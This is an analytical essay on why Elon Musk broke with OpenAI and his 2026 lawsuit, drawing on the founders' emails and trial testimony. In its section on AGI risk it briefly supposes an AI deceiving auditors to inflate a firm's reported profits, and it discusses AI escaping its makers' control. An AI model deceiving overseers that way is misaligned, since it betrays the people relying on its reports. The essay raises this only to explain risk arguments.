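# Elon Musk's break with OpenAI: AI risk, control and the lawsuit

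## What would make this a split over AI risk and not over control?

Elon Musk and Sam Altman were two of the eleven founders of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. It began in December 2015 as a nonprofit laboratory to develop artificial intelligence for the good of humanity. Musk contributed $38 million over the first years and left the board in February 2018. OpenAI then took on investors, and Musk accused Altman and another founder, Greg Brockman, of switching to moneymaking behind his back, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). He started a competing company, xAI, in 2023 and sued in 2024. Altman answered that Musk was trying to hobble OpenAI to benefit his own AI business, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *OpenAI avoided a costly court loss to Elon Musk* (2026). In May 2026 a jury unanimously found that Musk had sued too late, and the judge,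 Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, agreed and dismissed the case, Michigan Public (2026) reported.

That outcome leaves open why the founders fell out. The jurors answered only questions about the legal deadline, as The Decoder (2026) noted from the verdict form, and Gonzalez Rogers had made clear early on that she did not want a debate over AI's dangers in her courtroom. Musk's complaint can be read as being about safety, money, or his failure to get control of OpenAI.

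### The people and the companies

Musk runs the carmaker Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX. In 2015 Altman ran Y Combinator (YC), which invests in very young companies, and in 2019 he became chief executive of OpenAI's commercial arm. Brockman handled much of the early hiring and is now OpenAI's president. Ilya Sutskever, a research scientist, left Google to join and became chief scientist. Shivon Zilis was the go-between. In 2017 she wrote up what Brockman and Sutskever told her and passed it to Musk. She later sat on OpenAI's board, and as late as October 2022 Altman was asking her how to answer one of Musk's texts. She also has children with Musk, so her notes are valuable but come from someone with close ties to both sides.

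"OpenAI" refers to both the original nonprofit and its commercial arm. From 2019 the commercial arm was a capped-profit company controlled by the nonprofit's board. Investors could earn up to a fixed multiple of their money, and anything above that belonged to the nonprofit. For the first investors the multiple was 100, so someone who put in $10 million could take out at most $1 billion. In October 2025 OpenAI replaced this structure with a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose charter names a public purpose that directors must weigh alongside shareholders' interests. The nonprofit received 26 percent of it and Microsoft 27 percent.

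Microsoft agreed in 2016 to supply OpenAI with discounted computing and later became a major investor. Musk also sued Microsoft, alleging that it helped Altman and Brockman. Google DeepMind, led by Demis Hassabis, was the competitor the founders worried about most. Musk at one point wanted to attach OpenAI to Tesla.

xAI has changed its name twice. SpaceX bought it in February 2026 in a deal that valued the combined firm at $1.25 trillion, as reported by Gerut (2026), in *Elon Musk’s SpaceX buys xAI in stunning deal valued at $1.25 trillion*. It became SpaceXAI in July, and in October Musk posted that he would rename it again, to SpaceXSI, after President Trump began pushing the term "super intelligence"; Reuters' *Musk says he will rename SpaceXAI to SpaceXSI* (2026) carried the announcement, and the company took the new name that month.

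| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| May 2015 | Altman emails Musk about starting an AI project outside Google |
| December 2015 | OpenAI launches as a nonprofit |
| Summer 2017 | The founders negotiate over a for-profit company and who would control it; talks collapse in September |
| February 2018 | Musk leaves the board |
| March 2019 | OpenAI announces its capped-profit company |
| October 2022 | Musk texts Altman to complain of "a bait and switch" |
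| March 2023 | Musk founds xAI |
| February 2024 | Musk sues in a California state court; he files in federal court that August |
| October 2025 | OpenAI's commercial arm becomes a public benefit corporation |
| May 2026 | The jury finds that Musk sued too late, and the judge adopts the finding |

Most of what outsiders know about the founders' reasoning comes from their private messages. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, a compilation on the forum LessWrong, gathers them from court documents and two blog posts that OpenAI published in 2024. The compiler checked every email against the originals, so the wording is reliable. The selection is less reliable, because lawyers choose exhibits to win cases and OpenAI chose what to publish during a legal fight with Musk. Some passages are also redacted, and the founders settled a good deal by phone and in person, in talks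 that survive only in other people's summaries.

### AGI and what there is to fear from it

The founders were arguing about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which nobody had built. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work. (The draft Altman sent Musk in April 2018 had "creative work", but OpenAI dropped "creative" before publishing.) This definition is economic and does not depend on whether the system understands or feels anything. The charter does not specify how to count the tasks or how far the system must outperform humans. Ownership matters in this dispute because the owner of such a system could manage without most of the people whose cooperation the powerful normally need.

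A risk belief here means a view about how likely AI is to cause catastrophe, by what route, and what would reduce the danger. In their messages, the founders repeatedly discuss two routes to catastrophe and one argument about strategy.

Misalignment risk is the danger that a powerful AI pursues goals its makers did not intend. An AI told to raise a firm's reported profits, for example, might deceive the auditors because that is the most effective way to do it. OpenAI's draft announcement of its capped-profit company listed this first among its worries, as "machines pursuing goals misspecified by their operator". Brockman had emailed Musk in January 2018, "It doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies." For someone who thinks misalignment is the main danger, it matters who owns the AI mostly because some owners would be more cautious than others.

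Concentration-of-power risk is the danger that one person, company or state controls the most powerful AI and cannot be checked. This danger exists even if the AI works perfectly. Better alignment doesn't protect against it and could make it worse, since an obedient system does whatever its owner wants. In the draft charter, OpenAI committed to avoiding uses of AGI that would "unduly concentrate power".

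Then there is the race argument, the claim that a careful developer must stay at the frontier because a less careful one will otherwise get there first. Altman made it in the earliest email of the collection, on 25 May 2015. He had been wondering whether humanity could be stopped from developing AI, thought the answer was almost definitely no, and concluded that it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". Spelled out, the argument runs:

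1. Somebody will build AGI whatever we do.
2. The first to build it will have a large say in how things go.
3. We would handle it better than the others.
4. Only a laboratory at the frontier can be first.

The argument concludes that people who are afraid of AI should build it quickly. Its third step is the weakest, because almost anyone can believe it about himself. The argument also assumes that adding another competitor does not make the others move faster. OpenAI's leaders saw that problem, and the draft charter warned of a race late in AGI development that left no time for safety precautions. In the draft, OpenAI promised to stop competing with, and start helping, any safety-conscious project that came close to AGI first. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years.

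The remedies for these dangers conflict. Fear of misalignment is a reason to go slowly and keep dangerous methods away from reckless people, while fear of concentrated power is a reason to spread the technology around. The race argument is a reason to raise a great deal of money. Two people can therefore both call AI the greatest danger and still disagree about risk, either about how AI would cause harm or about how to prevent it.

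Two founders can also agree about AI risk and still fall out. Suppose Ines and Tom run a small AI laboratory. Both think the chance of catastrophe is 30 percent if a careless competitor builds AGI first, and 10 percent if their own laboratory does so with a careful person in charge. But each considers themselves careful, thinks the other cuts corners, and puts the figure at 20 percent with the other in charge. Each then has a reason to fight for the top job, even if neither is vain or greedy, because each thinks that winning it would lower the chance of catastrophe by ten percentage points.

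Now imagine a different Tom, who simply likes being in charge. He would give the same speeches. An offer might separate the two Toms where their words cannot. Say an outside board could run the laboratory at a risk that everybody puts at 12 percent. The frightened Tom would still rather have the job himself, since 10 is less than 12, but he should take the board over Ines, and certainly over walking out and leaving the place to her. The ambitious Tom has no particular reason to settle. (Even this is imperfect. A frightened man might refuse because he expects Ines to capture the board.)

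### Four explanations, and why they run together

The break may have happened because Musk and the others disagreed about how likely an AI catastrophe was, how it would come about, or what would prevent it. For example, one side might have thought AGI would be dangerous in a profit-seeking company, no matter who ran it, while the other thought falling behind Google was worse.

Alternatively, the split was over control. In 2017 the founders haggled over shares, board seats and who would be chief executive, and on this account Musk left because he could not get as much control as he wanted.

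A dispute over commercial structure is separate from one over control, though the two are easily confused. It concerns whether a charity can pay for frontier research and, if it can't, what it may promise investors. OpenAI's position in 2019 was that it had been unable to raise the billions it needed as a nonprofit. Its lawyers told the jury that it had to restructure to compete with Google DeepMind, according to The Decoder. People can disagree about structure without seeking control, as hospital trustees might when a commercial chain offers to buy the hospital and none of them wants to run the chain.

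The last possible explanation is personal rivalry. The Philadelphia Inquirer quoted Sarah Kreps, director of Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, as saying the trial was a reminder of how much AI's future depends on "a remarkably small group of powerful tech figures and their personal rivalries". OpenAI treated the suit throughout as sour grapes from a competitor. It also argued that Musk had tried to hire away its staff to build a rival AI business. Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* explains that the jurors never reached that defence. These are a defendant's accusations and should be treated with some caution. Rivalry may also have grown out of the break, in which case it could explain the bitterness of the lawsuit but not Musk's departure six years earlier.

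In practice the four are hard to separate. When Sutskever and Brockman wrote to Musk in September 2017, they reminded him that he feared Hassabis might create an "AGI dictatorship", said they feared it too, and objected to a structure that would let Musk become a dictator himself. Their objection was plainly both a belief about risk and a move in a negotiation over control. A fear that the wrong person will control AGI is a belief about risk, and it is also a strong motive for seeking control. Investment terms can involve both too. Altman told Musk in a 2022 text, included in the *OpenAI Email Archives*, that the capped-profit form allowed the board to cancel all equity if safety required it. The clause about shares was thus meant as a safety measure, and how well it worked would depend on who sat on the board. Even personal dislike can be part of a risk estimate, as Ines's low opinion of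 Tom is in hers.

The motives probably can't be separated, then, so it is more useful to ask whether the two sides would still have parted if they had held identical views about the dangers of AI and how to reduce them. If so, a difference in beliefs about risk did not divide them, however sincere those beliefs were. It could still be true that a shared fear made the fight over control much fiercer than a fight over an ordinary company would have been. This weaker claim is easy to believe and hard to refute, because it would fit nearly any struggle for an AGI laboratory.

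### Five tests

Nobody can test how 2017 would have gone with different founders, but the explanations predict different things, and the record can support some of these predictions and count against others.

1. **Did the stated beliefs differ before the break?** A difference that appeared only after February 2018 cannot have caused Musk to leave then. The best evidence is what the founders wrote privately, before they were bargaining over shares. Agreement at that stage would count heavily against the narrow risk explanation. A difference would only keep it in play, since people who disagree about one thing often part over another.

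2. **Did the objection appear when the risky act occurred, or when control was lost?** A person who thinks it dangerous to take investors' money or to keep research secret should object when OpenAI does it. Long silence followed by protest looks worse for him. It matters what he knew, though, because nobody can object to what others have hidden from him. The law on deadlines has a similar rule and starts the clock when the person discovered the harm or should have.

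3. **Would the objector have accepted the same structure under his own control?** If Musk would have been content with a for-profit OpenAI that he ran, profit as such was not his objection. This still would not show that he was insincere about the danger, because he might have believed, like Tom, that he was the safe pair of hands. Altman and the others face the same question about the structures they turned down and the ones they later adopted.

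4. **Did he later build AI differently?** Musk has had a free hand at xAI, and what a man does with his own company is better evidence than what he says about somebody else's. The difficulty is that the race argument can excuse almost any haste: a careful developer who starts late may say that he has to catch up first. It is a much poorer excuse for skipping precautions that cost little time, such as publishing a safety framework (a policy on which dangerous abilities the developer tests for and what it does on finding them) or a system card (a report on a model's abilities, tests and safeguards). Those cheap precautions are the place to look.

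5. **Did the dispute ease when stated beliefs came together?** If the quarrel was about what AI might do, growing agreement on that should have cooled it. I would expect this to be the weakest of the five, were it not for how long the dispute has lasted.

Lawsuits and grudges can outlast their original cause, so the quarrel might have begun with a disagreement about the danger of AI even if it continued after the two sides came to agree about it.

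## What did OpenAI's founders believe about AI risk in 2015 and 2016?

In 2015 and 2016, before they began to fight over shares, the founders mostly agreed about AI risk. Musk and Altman both thought AI might wipe out humanity, wanted governments to regulate it, and thought it would be bad if Google built AGI first. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), describing evidence from before the trial, reported that the two men bonded in 2015 over a plan to build AI more safely than Google or Facebook would. The known differences among the founders were fairly small. Musk thought AGI might be closer than Sutskever did, and he worried most about Google's DeepMind.

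### Musk's warnings and the quarrel with Larry Page

Musk seems to have picked up the worry from Hassabis, a co-founder of DeepMind. They met in 2012, and Musk explained that a colony on Mars might preserve human consciousness if a war or an asteroid ruined the Earth. Hassabis told him to add superintelligent machines to the list of threats. Musk then invested $5 million in DeepMind to monitor its work, according to *Inside Elon Musk's Struggle for the Future of AI*, an extract from Isaacson's biography of Musk (Isaacson, 2023). This is consistent with what Musk told CNBC in June 2014, when he said he invested in AI because he liked to "keep an eye on" it (The Register, 2014).

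That October he told an audience at MIT that AI was probably "our biggest existential threat" and that building it was like "summoning the demon". He also brought up regulation. In The Register's transcript he said scientists increasingly wanted oversight, but in the transcript from CSER, a Cambridge University centre that studies existential risk, he said he was "increasingly inclined" to want it himself. His conduct fits the CSER version better, since by Isaacson's account he met President Obama in May 2015, urged him to regulate AI, and concluded that Obama understood but would not act.

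In January 2015 he also gave $10 million to the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that the physicist Max Tegmark had co-founded (Galef, 2015, *Elon Musk donates $10M to our research program*). The money was for research on making AI systems robust and getting them to do "what we want them to do" (Robohub, 2015, *Elon Musk donates $10M to keep AI beneficial*), so Musk was funding research on misalignment before OpenAI existed. The same month he, Sutskever and Hassabis attended the institute's conference in Puerto Rico (Tegmark, 2017, *Life 3.0*).

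By then Hassabis worked for Google. According to Isaacson, Musk had heard at the end of 2013 that Google's co-founder Larry Page, an old friend, meant to buy DeepMind. Musk and another friend, Luke Nosek, tried to raise the money to stop the sale, and Musk told Hassabis on a Skype call, "The future of AI should not be controlled by Larry." Google announced the purchase in January 2014. *Ego, fear and money* (Metz, Weise and colleagues, 2023) reported that DeepMind's founders had insisted on a ban on military uses and an independent board to oversee any AGI. Musk sat on the board, but decided it was worthless after its only meeting, at SpaceX.

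At the 2026 trial, Musk testified, "The reason OpenAI exists is because Larry Page called me a 'specieist,'" according to Roytburg (2026) in *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people*. The word means someone who favours his own species, in this case humans over digital minds. Tegmark described the quarrel in print years before the lawsuit. He was at the party where it took place, which Musk and his wife gave in Napa Valley on 18 July 2015.

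According to Tegmark, Page believed that digital life was the natural and desirable next step in cosmic evolution. He thought the outcome would almost certainly be good if people let digital minds go free instead of trying to stop or enslave them, and that life would need to be digital to spread through the galaxy. He feared that paranoia about AI would delay all this, or that the military would take AI over. Musk kept asking how Page could be so confident that digital life wouldn't destroy everything people care about, and at times Page called him a specieist.

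Musk's sworn account of Page is harsher than Tegmark's, which describes an optimist. Musk said he had asked Page what would happen if AI wiped out all humans, and that Page had answered that this would be fine so long as the AI survived, according to Aaj News' *Key takeaways from Musk's testimony at OpenAI trial*. Metz and colleagues, whose sources included two of the party guests, put Page somewhere in between. They report that he predicted many kinds of intelligence would compete and the best would win. Tegmark's gentler account is easier to believe because he had some reason to side with Musk, who had just given Tegmark's institute $10 million. None of these accounts includes Page's own recollection.

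If Page first used the word in July 2015, it can't be the reason OpenAI was founded, because Altman had proposed the laboratory to Musk that May and Musk had agreed to a detailed plan in June. Isaacson, however, puts the quarrel at Musk's birthday party in 2013. The two men may well have had the same argument more than once, since Musk often stayed at Page's house and talked about AI late into the night.

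Musk saw the danger of AI and Page's control of Google as one problem. He said on a podcast in 2023 that Google had perhaps two-thirds of the world's AI researchers and practically unlimited money, and that Page "did not care about safety" (quoted in Mollman, 2023, *What Elon Musk has said about Ilya Sutskever*). On that view, both misalignment and concentrated power were reasons to get AI away from Google, but neither determined who should have it instead.

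### Altman's case for building it

Altman had written about his own fears before he approached Musk. In a two-part blog post early in 2015, he called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. He thought an engineered virus was more certain to happen but unlikely to kill everyone. The machine, he thought, might use up what people need to live while pursuing some other goal, with no more malice than people feel toward bacteria when they wash their hands. As a student in Stanford's AI lab, he had learned that programs often reach their goals in ways nobody predicted. He guessed that such a machine was decades away, but warned that progress might look slow and then suddenly become very fast.

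The second half of the post was about regulation. Altman wanted companies to periodically show a government agency what their systems could do. Past some checkpoint, developers might have to work on computers cut off from any network and have a human approve each round of a system's self-improvement. He wasn't very optimistic that this would prevent anything but accidents. He wrote that the rules would ideally slow down the bad guys and speed up the good guys.

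Altman's email to Musk on 25 May took up that last idea. According to the *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, he had concluded that nothing would stop humanity from developing AI, and he asked whether YC should start a "Manhattan Project for AI". He thought he could recruit many of the top 50 or so researchers. Under his plan, a nonprofit would hold the technology for the world, the staff would earn what they might at a successful startup, and the project would support all regulation. Musk replied two hours later that it was "probably worth a conversation".

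Some steps of this race argument are weaker than others. Its starting point, that somebody will build AGI whatever we do, is hard to reconcile with Altman's blog post. He had predicted there that a large, rich group would build it first, probably with American companies involved, and that those companies would keep their lead under a little regulation. If so, the US government could at least have slowed AI development. Altman could reply that this wouldn't have stopped it, but more time would have made founding a laboratory less urgent.

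The next step in the argument is that whoever builds AGI first will have a large say in what follows. That depends on how big their lead is. If five companies build it within a few months of one another, being first may not matter much. Altman said only that the first such system "seems" very important.

Altman's May email gives no reason to expect that another lab would do better than Google. A month later he wrote that his lab would use AI for "individual empowerment", which he called the distributed and probably safest version of the future, and would treat safety as "a first-class requirement". But the people at DeepMind had much the same credentials. Hassabis had warned Musk about AI and had made Google accept an ethics board. Altman's argument that his lab would be safer therefore works only for someone who thinks Page would overrule Hassabis.

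The claim that only a laboratory at the frontier can be first is almost true by definition. It was also the expensive part of the founders' argument, because it committed them to matching Google's spending on people and, before long, on computers.

The obvious objection is that a new laboratory speeds up the race. In the example of Ines and Tom, the chance of catastrophe is 30 percent if Google builds AGI first and 10 percent if the new laboratory does. If the new laboratory has a one-in-four chance of winning, the overall risk drops from 30 percent to 25 percent. But if the added competition makes everybody hurry, and this adds six percentage points whoever wins, the risk rises to 31 percent and the founders would have done better not to start the laboratory. Altman doesn't address the size of that second effect in his email.

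OpenAI probably sped up the AI race somewhat, at least in the market for researchers. In November 2015 Musk wanted to announce $1 billion in funding instead of $100 million, so that OpenAI wouldn't sound "hopeless" next to Google and Facebook. On the day of the launch Altman heard that DeepMind was about to make everyone massive counteroffers, and he asked to raise salaries by $100,000 to $200,000 a year. Two months later Musk called for "a high sense of urgency" and a significant result within six to nine months. But the bidding had started well before OpenAI. In 2012 Google paid $44 million to hire the researcher Geoffrey Hinton and two of his students, one of them Sutskever, after an auction that Metz and colleagues describe.

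### Five people and a founding statement

On 24 June 2015 Altman sent Musk a plan for governing the laboratory. A foundation would own the technology and use it "for the good of the world". If it wasn't obvious what that meant, five people would decide: Musk, Altman, Bill Gates, the eBay founder Pierre Omidyar and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. The researchers' bonuses would not depend on what they built, which Altman hoped would remove some of the conflict of interest. The group would keep discussing "what work should be open-sourced and what shouldn't". Altman also suggested delaying a public letter on regulation until the laboratory had started.

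At eleven at night, Musk replied, "Agree on all". Such a short, late reply is weak evidence that he had thought carefully, but he was agreeing to quite specific terms. He would have one vote in five, and some of the work might stay secret. Neither man mentioned a tension in the plan, which was meant to distribute the power of AI but left the hard decisions to five people, at least four of them very rich.

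By November the five had become a board of Musk, Altman and Sutskever, who would elect two outsiders. Altman proposed a bylaw requiring the board's consent before OpenAI released any technology that might endanger humanity. Musk's reply didn't mention the bylaw. He wanted more independence from YC, and he thought that paying people a nonprofit salary plus YC stock muddied their incentives. He wrote that it was "probably better to have a standard C corp with a parallel nonprofit" (a C corp is an ordinary American company with shareholders). OpenAI (2024) published this email as evidence that he had questioned the nonprofit form from the start. The email shows that he had no objection in principle to a company alongside the charity, but not that he wanted the company to control the charity or to make anybody rich.

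Musk drafted the opening of the launch announcement on 8 December. He wrote that OpenAI would spread AI "as broadly as possible", as an extension of "all individual human wills", so that its power would not be "overly concentrated". Altman's edit, an hour later, kept all of that in slightly plainer words. Neither version mentions an AI that escapes its makers' control, though both men had warned about that in public. They may have left this out because talk of extinction might have put researchers off. Musk told Altman that "the whole point of this release is to attract top talent".

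### How open was OpenAI meant to be?

At OpenAI's launch, the journalist Steven Levy asked whether giving AI away might also help a "Dr. Evil". Altman answered that many AIs would work together to stop the occasional bad actor, and that anything OpenAI developed "will be available to everyone". Musk said the founders had debated the question quite a bit and thought many AIs were probably better than a few.

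Within a week, the blogger Scott Alexander attacked the idea in *Should AI Be Open?* (Alexander, 2015), which quoted the interview and argued that the idea rested on two assumptions. The first was that AI would improve slowly enough for many AIs to remain roughly equal and keep one another in check. In a "hard takeoff", where a system goes from about the level of a cow to far beyond human in weeks, the first such system would have no equals. The second was that owners would be able to control their AIs. Alexander thought this so unlikely that he would be relieved to learn that even a malicious owner could do it.

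Alexander preferred to imagine a race between Dr. Good, who tests her AI until she is sure it's safe, and Dr. Amoral, who just wants to finish. Skipping the tests is faster, so Dr. Amoral wins any fair race. The best hope is that the good researchers all join Dr. Good and get far ahead. But if she then publishes her methods, Dr. Amoral can download them and switch on the AI while she is still testing. Openness therefore lets the most careless person decide when the AI is switched on. Alexander granted that openness guards against an AI monopoly, but he thought a monopoly, which a government could break up, was a much smaller evil than extinction.

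On 2 January 2016 someone whose name is blacked out in the court documents sent Musk a link to Alexander's essay and warned him that open-sourcing AI was no "panacea" and might increase the danger. Musk forwarded the email to Altman, Sutskever and Brockman within minutes, and Sutskever answered in less than an hour. He didn't dispute the essay's reasoning, and wrote that if a hard takeoff was coming and safe AI was harder to build than unsafe AI, open-sourcing everything would help someone unscrupulous with a lot of hardware. He thought OpenAI should therefore "start being less open" as AGI came nearer. He wrote that the "Open" in the name meant that everyone should share the fruits of AI once it existed, and that it was "totally OK to not share the science". For the time being, he considered sharing everything the right strategy "for recruitment purposes".

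Five minutes later Musk replied, "Yup".

In 2023 Musk wrote that he had named the company "Open" AI because it was to be open source, and that it had become "closed source" and "maximum-profit" under Microsoft's effective control, as Mollman reported. He told CNBC that OpenAI was intended to be the opposite of Google, which was closed and for-profit, according to Fortune (2023). Closing the research was a betrayal if the founders had promised one another to publish everything for good, but the "Yup" is strong evidence that they had not.

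Musk's one-word reply might not count for much by itself, but he had also agreed in June 2015 to a plan under which some work would stay closed, and he agreed again in March 2016. That month, a fact checker from *Wired* asked whether OpenAI was giving away all of its research, and Brockman drafted an answer for Musk to approve. He wrote that OpenAI was doing so for now, but that in the longer term it might be better not to share a dangerous technology immediately, though OpenAI would still give away "all the benefits". Musk replied to the draft, "Sounds good".

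The exchange doesn't answer all of Musk's complaint, though. Sutskever's reason for becoming less open was safety, while Musk accused OpenAI of doing it for money. Someone can consistently accept secrecy for the first reason and object to it for the second. Also, people who joined or gave money because of the launch interview had heard Altman say "everyone", without the private qualification.

People who worked on AI safety disagreed about openness, as Krakovna (2016) noted that August in *Clopen AI*, so the founders were not ignoring a settled expert view. Many of these people feared concentrated power, as Musk did. Even Nick Bostrom, the philosopher whose book on superintelligence Alexander relied on, offered only a "preliminary analysis" of which kinds of openness were desirable (Bostrom (2016), in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*).

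### DeepMind and Microsoft

In his private emails of 2016, Musk usually identified the danger as DeepMind. In February he told the others that the chance of DeepMind creating "a deep mind" was rising every year and would probably pass 10 percent within two or three years. He added that the missing concepts didn't sound "super hard". Sutskever disagreed, replying that the field still lacked key ideas. He listed several unsolved problems, including learning without labelled examples and carrying knowledge from one task to another. Their disagreement about how near AGI was is the clearest difference of belief between the founders in these two years, but it didn't lead the two men to different conclusions about what OpenAI should do.

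Three days later, in a discussion of salaries, Musk wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress". He thought it would be very bad news if DeepMind won, because of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". (The following year Sutskever and Brockman would remind him of this fear of an AI dictatorship and use it against him.) When a *New York Times* columnist asked him in April to respond to Mark Zuckerberg, who had called such fears hysterical, Musk said he had founded OpenAI to approach AI with caution and to make sure that no single company or person controlled it. He hadn't forgotten about misalignment, but when he wrote to his colleagues he returned to concentrated power.

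Musk seems to have been less worried about Microsoft. In September 2016 it offered OpenAI $60 million worth of computing over three years for $10 million, if OpenAI would try out Microsoft's software tools and "evangelize" them to other researchers. Musk wrote that the terms made him feel "nauseous". He wanted no contract and no promotion, only spare computing time that either side could cut off at any time. Altman said he'd had the same reaction and that Microsoft had already agreed to drop the promotion clause. Four days later Microsoft accepted a version with no promotion, which either side could end at any time. Musk said it was worth far more than $50 million not to look like Microsoft's "marketing bitch", so the deal was fine as long as Microsoft didn't use it in its marketing.

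Musk was protecting OpenAI's independence and image. There is nothing in the exchange about AI safety or what Microsoft might gain from OpenAI's research. That potential gain became a large part of his complaint once Microsoft was an investor. At the trial he took credit for the relationship with Microsoft, testifying that only he could get its chief executive, Satya Nadella, to pick up the phone.

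Altman had mentioned in passing that the purpose of a contract with Microsoft was to make sure the researchers would have computers available. By the next summer, Sutskever was asking for about eight times as many processors, and the founders had begun to doubt that a nonprofit could pay for them.

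## What was the 2017 fight over control about?

The fight started with the price of computers. In February 2016 Sutskever had told Musk that large clusters of machines helped but mattered less than ideas. By June 2017 he had changed his mind. He explained in an update to Musk that a big cluster used to let a laboratory run many experiments at once but didn't speed up any single one, so a university could keep up with Google. Researchers had since learned to spread one experiment over hundreds of chips, and he estimated that the smallest competitive cluster had become 10 to 100 times larger. Musk replied the next morning that they should find the cheapest way to make sure computing power wasn't a constraint.

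In a memo of 12 July, published in the *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, Sutskever estimated how much hardware OpenAI needed. He wrote that AI breakthroughs had consistently come from models that took seven to ten days to train. When experiments take longer, researchers lose track of the problem, and when they take less time, researchers use a bigger model. He argued that the speed of the machines therefore limits what anyone can discover, and he expected that with fast enough machines researchers would find the right algorithms. OpenAI had 600 graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that do most of the computation in training. He estimated that Google Brain, Google's other AI laboratory, had about 100,000. He wanted 5,000 as soon as possible, which would cost up to $12 million to buy and $5 million to $6 million to run over the next year. Spending would have to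 grow exponentially after that, but he saw reason to believe that AGI would take less than $10 billion in hardware. He thought it might arrive in as little as six to eight years.

A charity could have paid the first of these bills, which came to less than half of the $38 million or so that Musk gave between December 2015 and May 2017, the dates PBS reported. The $10 billion was about 260 times what Musk had given, and Sutskever was assuming that AI hardware would get ten times faster every year for four or five years. Altman told the jury in 2026 that only a for-profit structure could raise the money OpenAI needed, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026). That may be true of the billions, but OpenAI didn't need billions yet. In private notes from November 2017, which appear in OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026), Brockman put the need for 2018 at no more than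 $150 million and thought that more money wouldn't speed up the work at that point.

### All of them wanted a company

Musk was open to a for-profit company by 13 July. Brockman met him that day and told Zilis that evening that Musk had said to do whatever was needed about the GPUs. Musk had also said that a nonprofit was definitely right early on but might not be right now, and Brockman and Sutskever agreed. They had talked about merging with Cerebras, a startup that designed AI chips. A week later, Sutskever's regular update to Musk listed "Designing the for-profit structure" among the coming tasks.

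One of Musk's reasons for leaving the nonprofit form was a fear about who would end up with the technology. On 21 July he forwarded an article about China's plan to lead the world in AI and wrote that Beijing would do whatever it took to get OpenAI's work, which was "Maybe another reason to change course." Brockman replied with a timetable in which OpenAI would be a nonprofit until the end of 2017, a for-profit company from 2018, and a government project at some unknown date. On 11 August OpenAI's program beat the best human players at the one-on-one version of Dota 2, a competitive video game. That night Musk called the win "the triggering event" and told the others it was time for the next step.

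According to notes of a call in September, Musk wanted OpenAI to become an "essentially philanthropic endeavor" that was also a B-corp (the founders' loose name for a public benefit corporation) or C-corp, and he said they must not lose the moral high ground. Sutskever disliked the idea of putting an ordinary company next to the nonprofit, because nothing would bind the company to the mission. He preferred a new entity whose mission was to minimise existential risk by building friendly AGI. Musk agreed this sounded better and said the nonprofit should still exist "in some form". Years later, his lawyers quoted his remark about philanthropy in a court filing but left out the mention of a B-corp or C-corp, as OpenAI pointed out when it published the notes. On 15 September his wealth manager, Jared Birchall, registered a public benefit corporation called Open Artificial Intelligence Technologies,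 Inc.

Musk didn't deny any of this at the trial. Local News Matters reported that he testified he had no problem with a for-profit company that served the nonprofit, but objected to the subsidiary becoming the "main event". The 2017 quarrel was about who would own and run a company that all four men wanted.

### Seven open questions

In late August, Brockman and Sutskever discussed their worries with Zilis. She organized them into seven questions and sent these to Musk just after midnight on August 28, adding that she was not advocating any of it.

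| Question | What Brockman and Sutskever told Zilis |
|---|---|
| Who controls the company at first? | They wondered whether Musk needed absolute control, or whether everyone else together could overrule him |
| For how long? | No one person may have absolute control of AGI, and power must spread after two to three years whatever happens to the three of them |
| How much time will Musk give? | They didn't know whether he meant one hour a week or ten |
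| What will he do with it? | They felt confident about software and hoped for his help with hardware |
| How much control for how much time? | More time could buy more control, but they would not accept less time and more control |
| How do the founders divide the shares? | Brockman leaned toward an equal split, and they worried that the employees' pool was too small |
| How much should the company raise? | Much more than $100 million at the start, because the data centre alone would cost that |

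The only one of these points that Zilis marked as non-negotiable was the "ironclad agreement" that nobody would have absolute control of AGI. She thought the two men might accept "near full control" for Musk if he spent five to ten hours a week on the company and the arrangement ended after two or three years. She also thought they would each settle for a stake a little above a tenth of his, or about 6 percent if Musk held 55 percent.

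Musk replied seven minutes later that this was "very annoying". He asked Zilis to encourage them to start a company, and wrote that he'd had enough.

That month the founders also had an angry meeting about shares. Brockman testified that Musk came around the table so fast that Brockman thought Musk would hit him. According to LBC, Musk had heard a proposal he disliked and said, "I decline." He picked up a painting of Sutskever's and walked out, saying he would withhold new funding until they settled the matter.

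Musk first demanded 90 percent of the equity, according to Altman's testimony, which DW reported. By 4 September he had lowered his demand, and Brockman wrote to Zilis that Musk sounded "fairly non-negotiable" about having between 50 and 60 percent. (OpenAI's commentary attributes that message to Zilis, but the order of the exchange suggests that Brockman wrote it in answer to her questions.) Musk testified about a term sheet that gave him 51 percent. OpenAI wrote that he explained his demand on a call, telling the others that he didn't care about equity personally but needed $80 billion for a city on Mars. Brockman told the jury much the same.

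Altman testified that he wanted to "stand up for Greg and Ilya", whose work he thought Musk's proposals undervalued, according to Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026). So the others did bargain over money. But in the same messages of 4 September, Zilis asked what power a given percentage of shares would carry, since the proposal seemed to leave all the power with the board. Under such a plan, control of AGI would depend on board seats, and shares would only determine who got rich. Musk could therefore own more than half the company without running it, or run it while owning much less.

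### Could anyone have diluted Musk's control?

Early on 13 September Musk emailed Sutskever and Brockman a plan for the board. Sutskever, Brockman and Altman would fill three seats elected by common stockholders. Investors in the first round, a large majority of which would be Musk's money, could appoint four more directors. Each new lead investor or ally would probably add another, and some directors would be independent. He aimed for a board of 12, or more like 16 if it "really ends up deciding the fate of the world".

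Musk wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company, but this will change quickly". On a board of 16 he would have a quarter of the votes, which he called his minimum comfort level. He and the other founders would have seven votes, and he wrote that if everyone else they had invited was truly against them, "we should probably lose." His willingness to say so suggests that he was not set on ruling alone.

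The difficulty is that expanding the board to 16 required all but one of the existing directors to approve each new member. Removing a director took the same majority. The table rests on the assumptions that Musk's four directors vote together and that a simple majority decides ordinary business.

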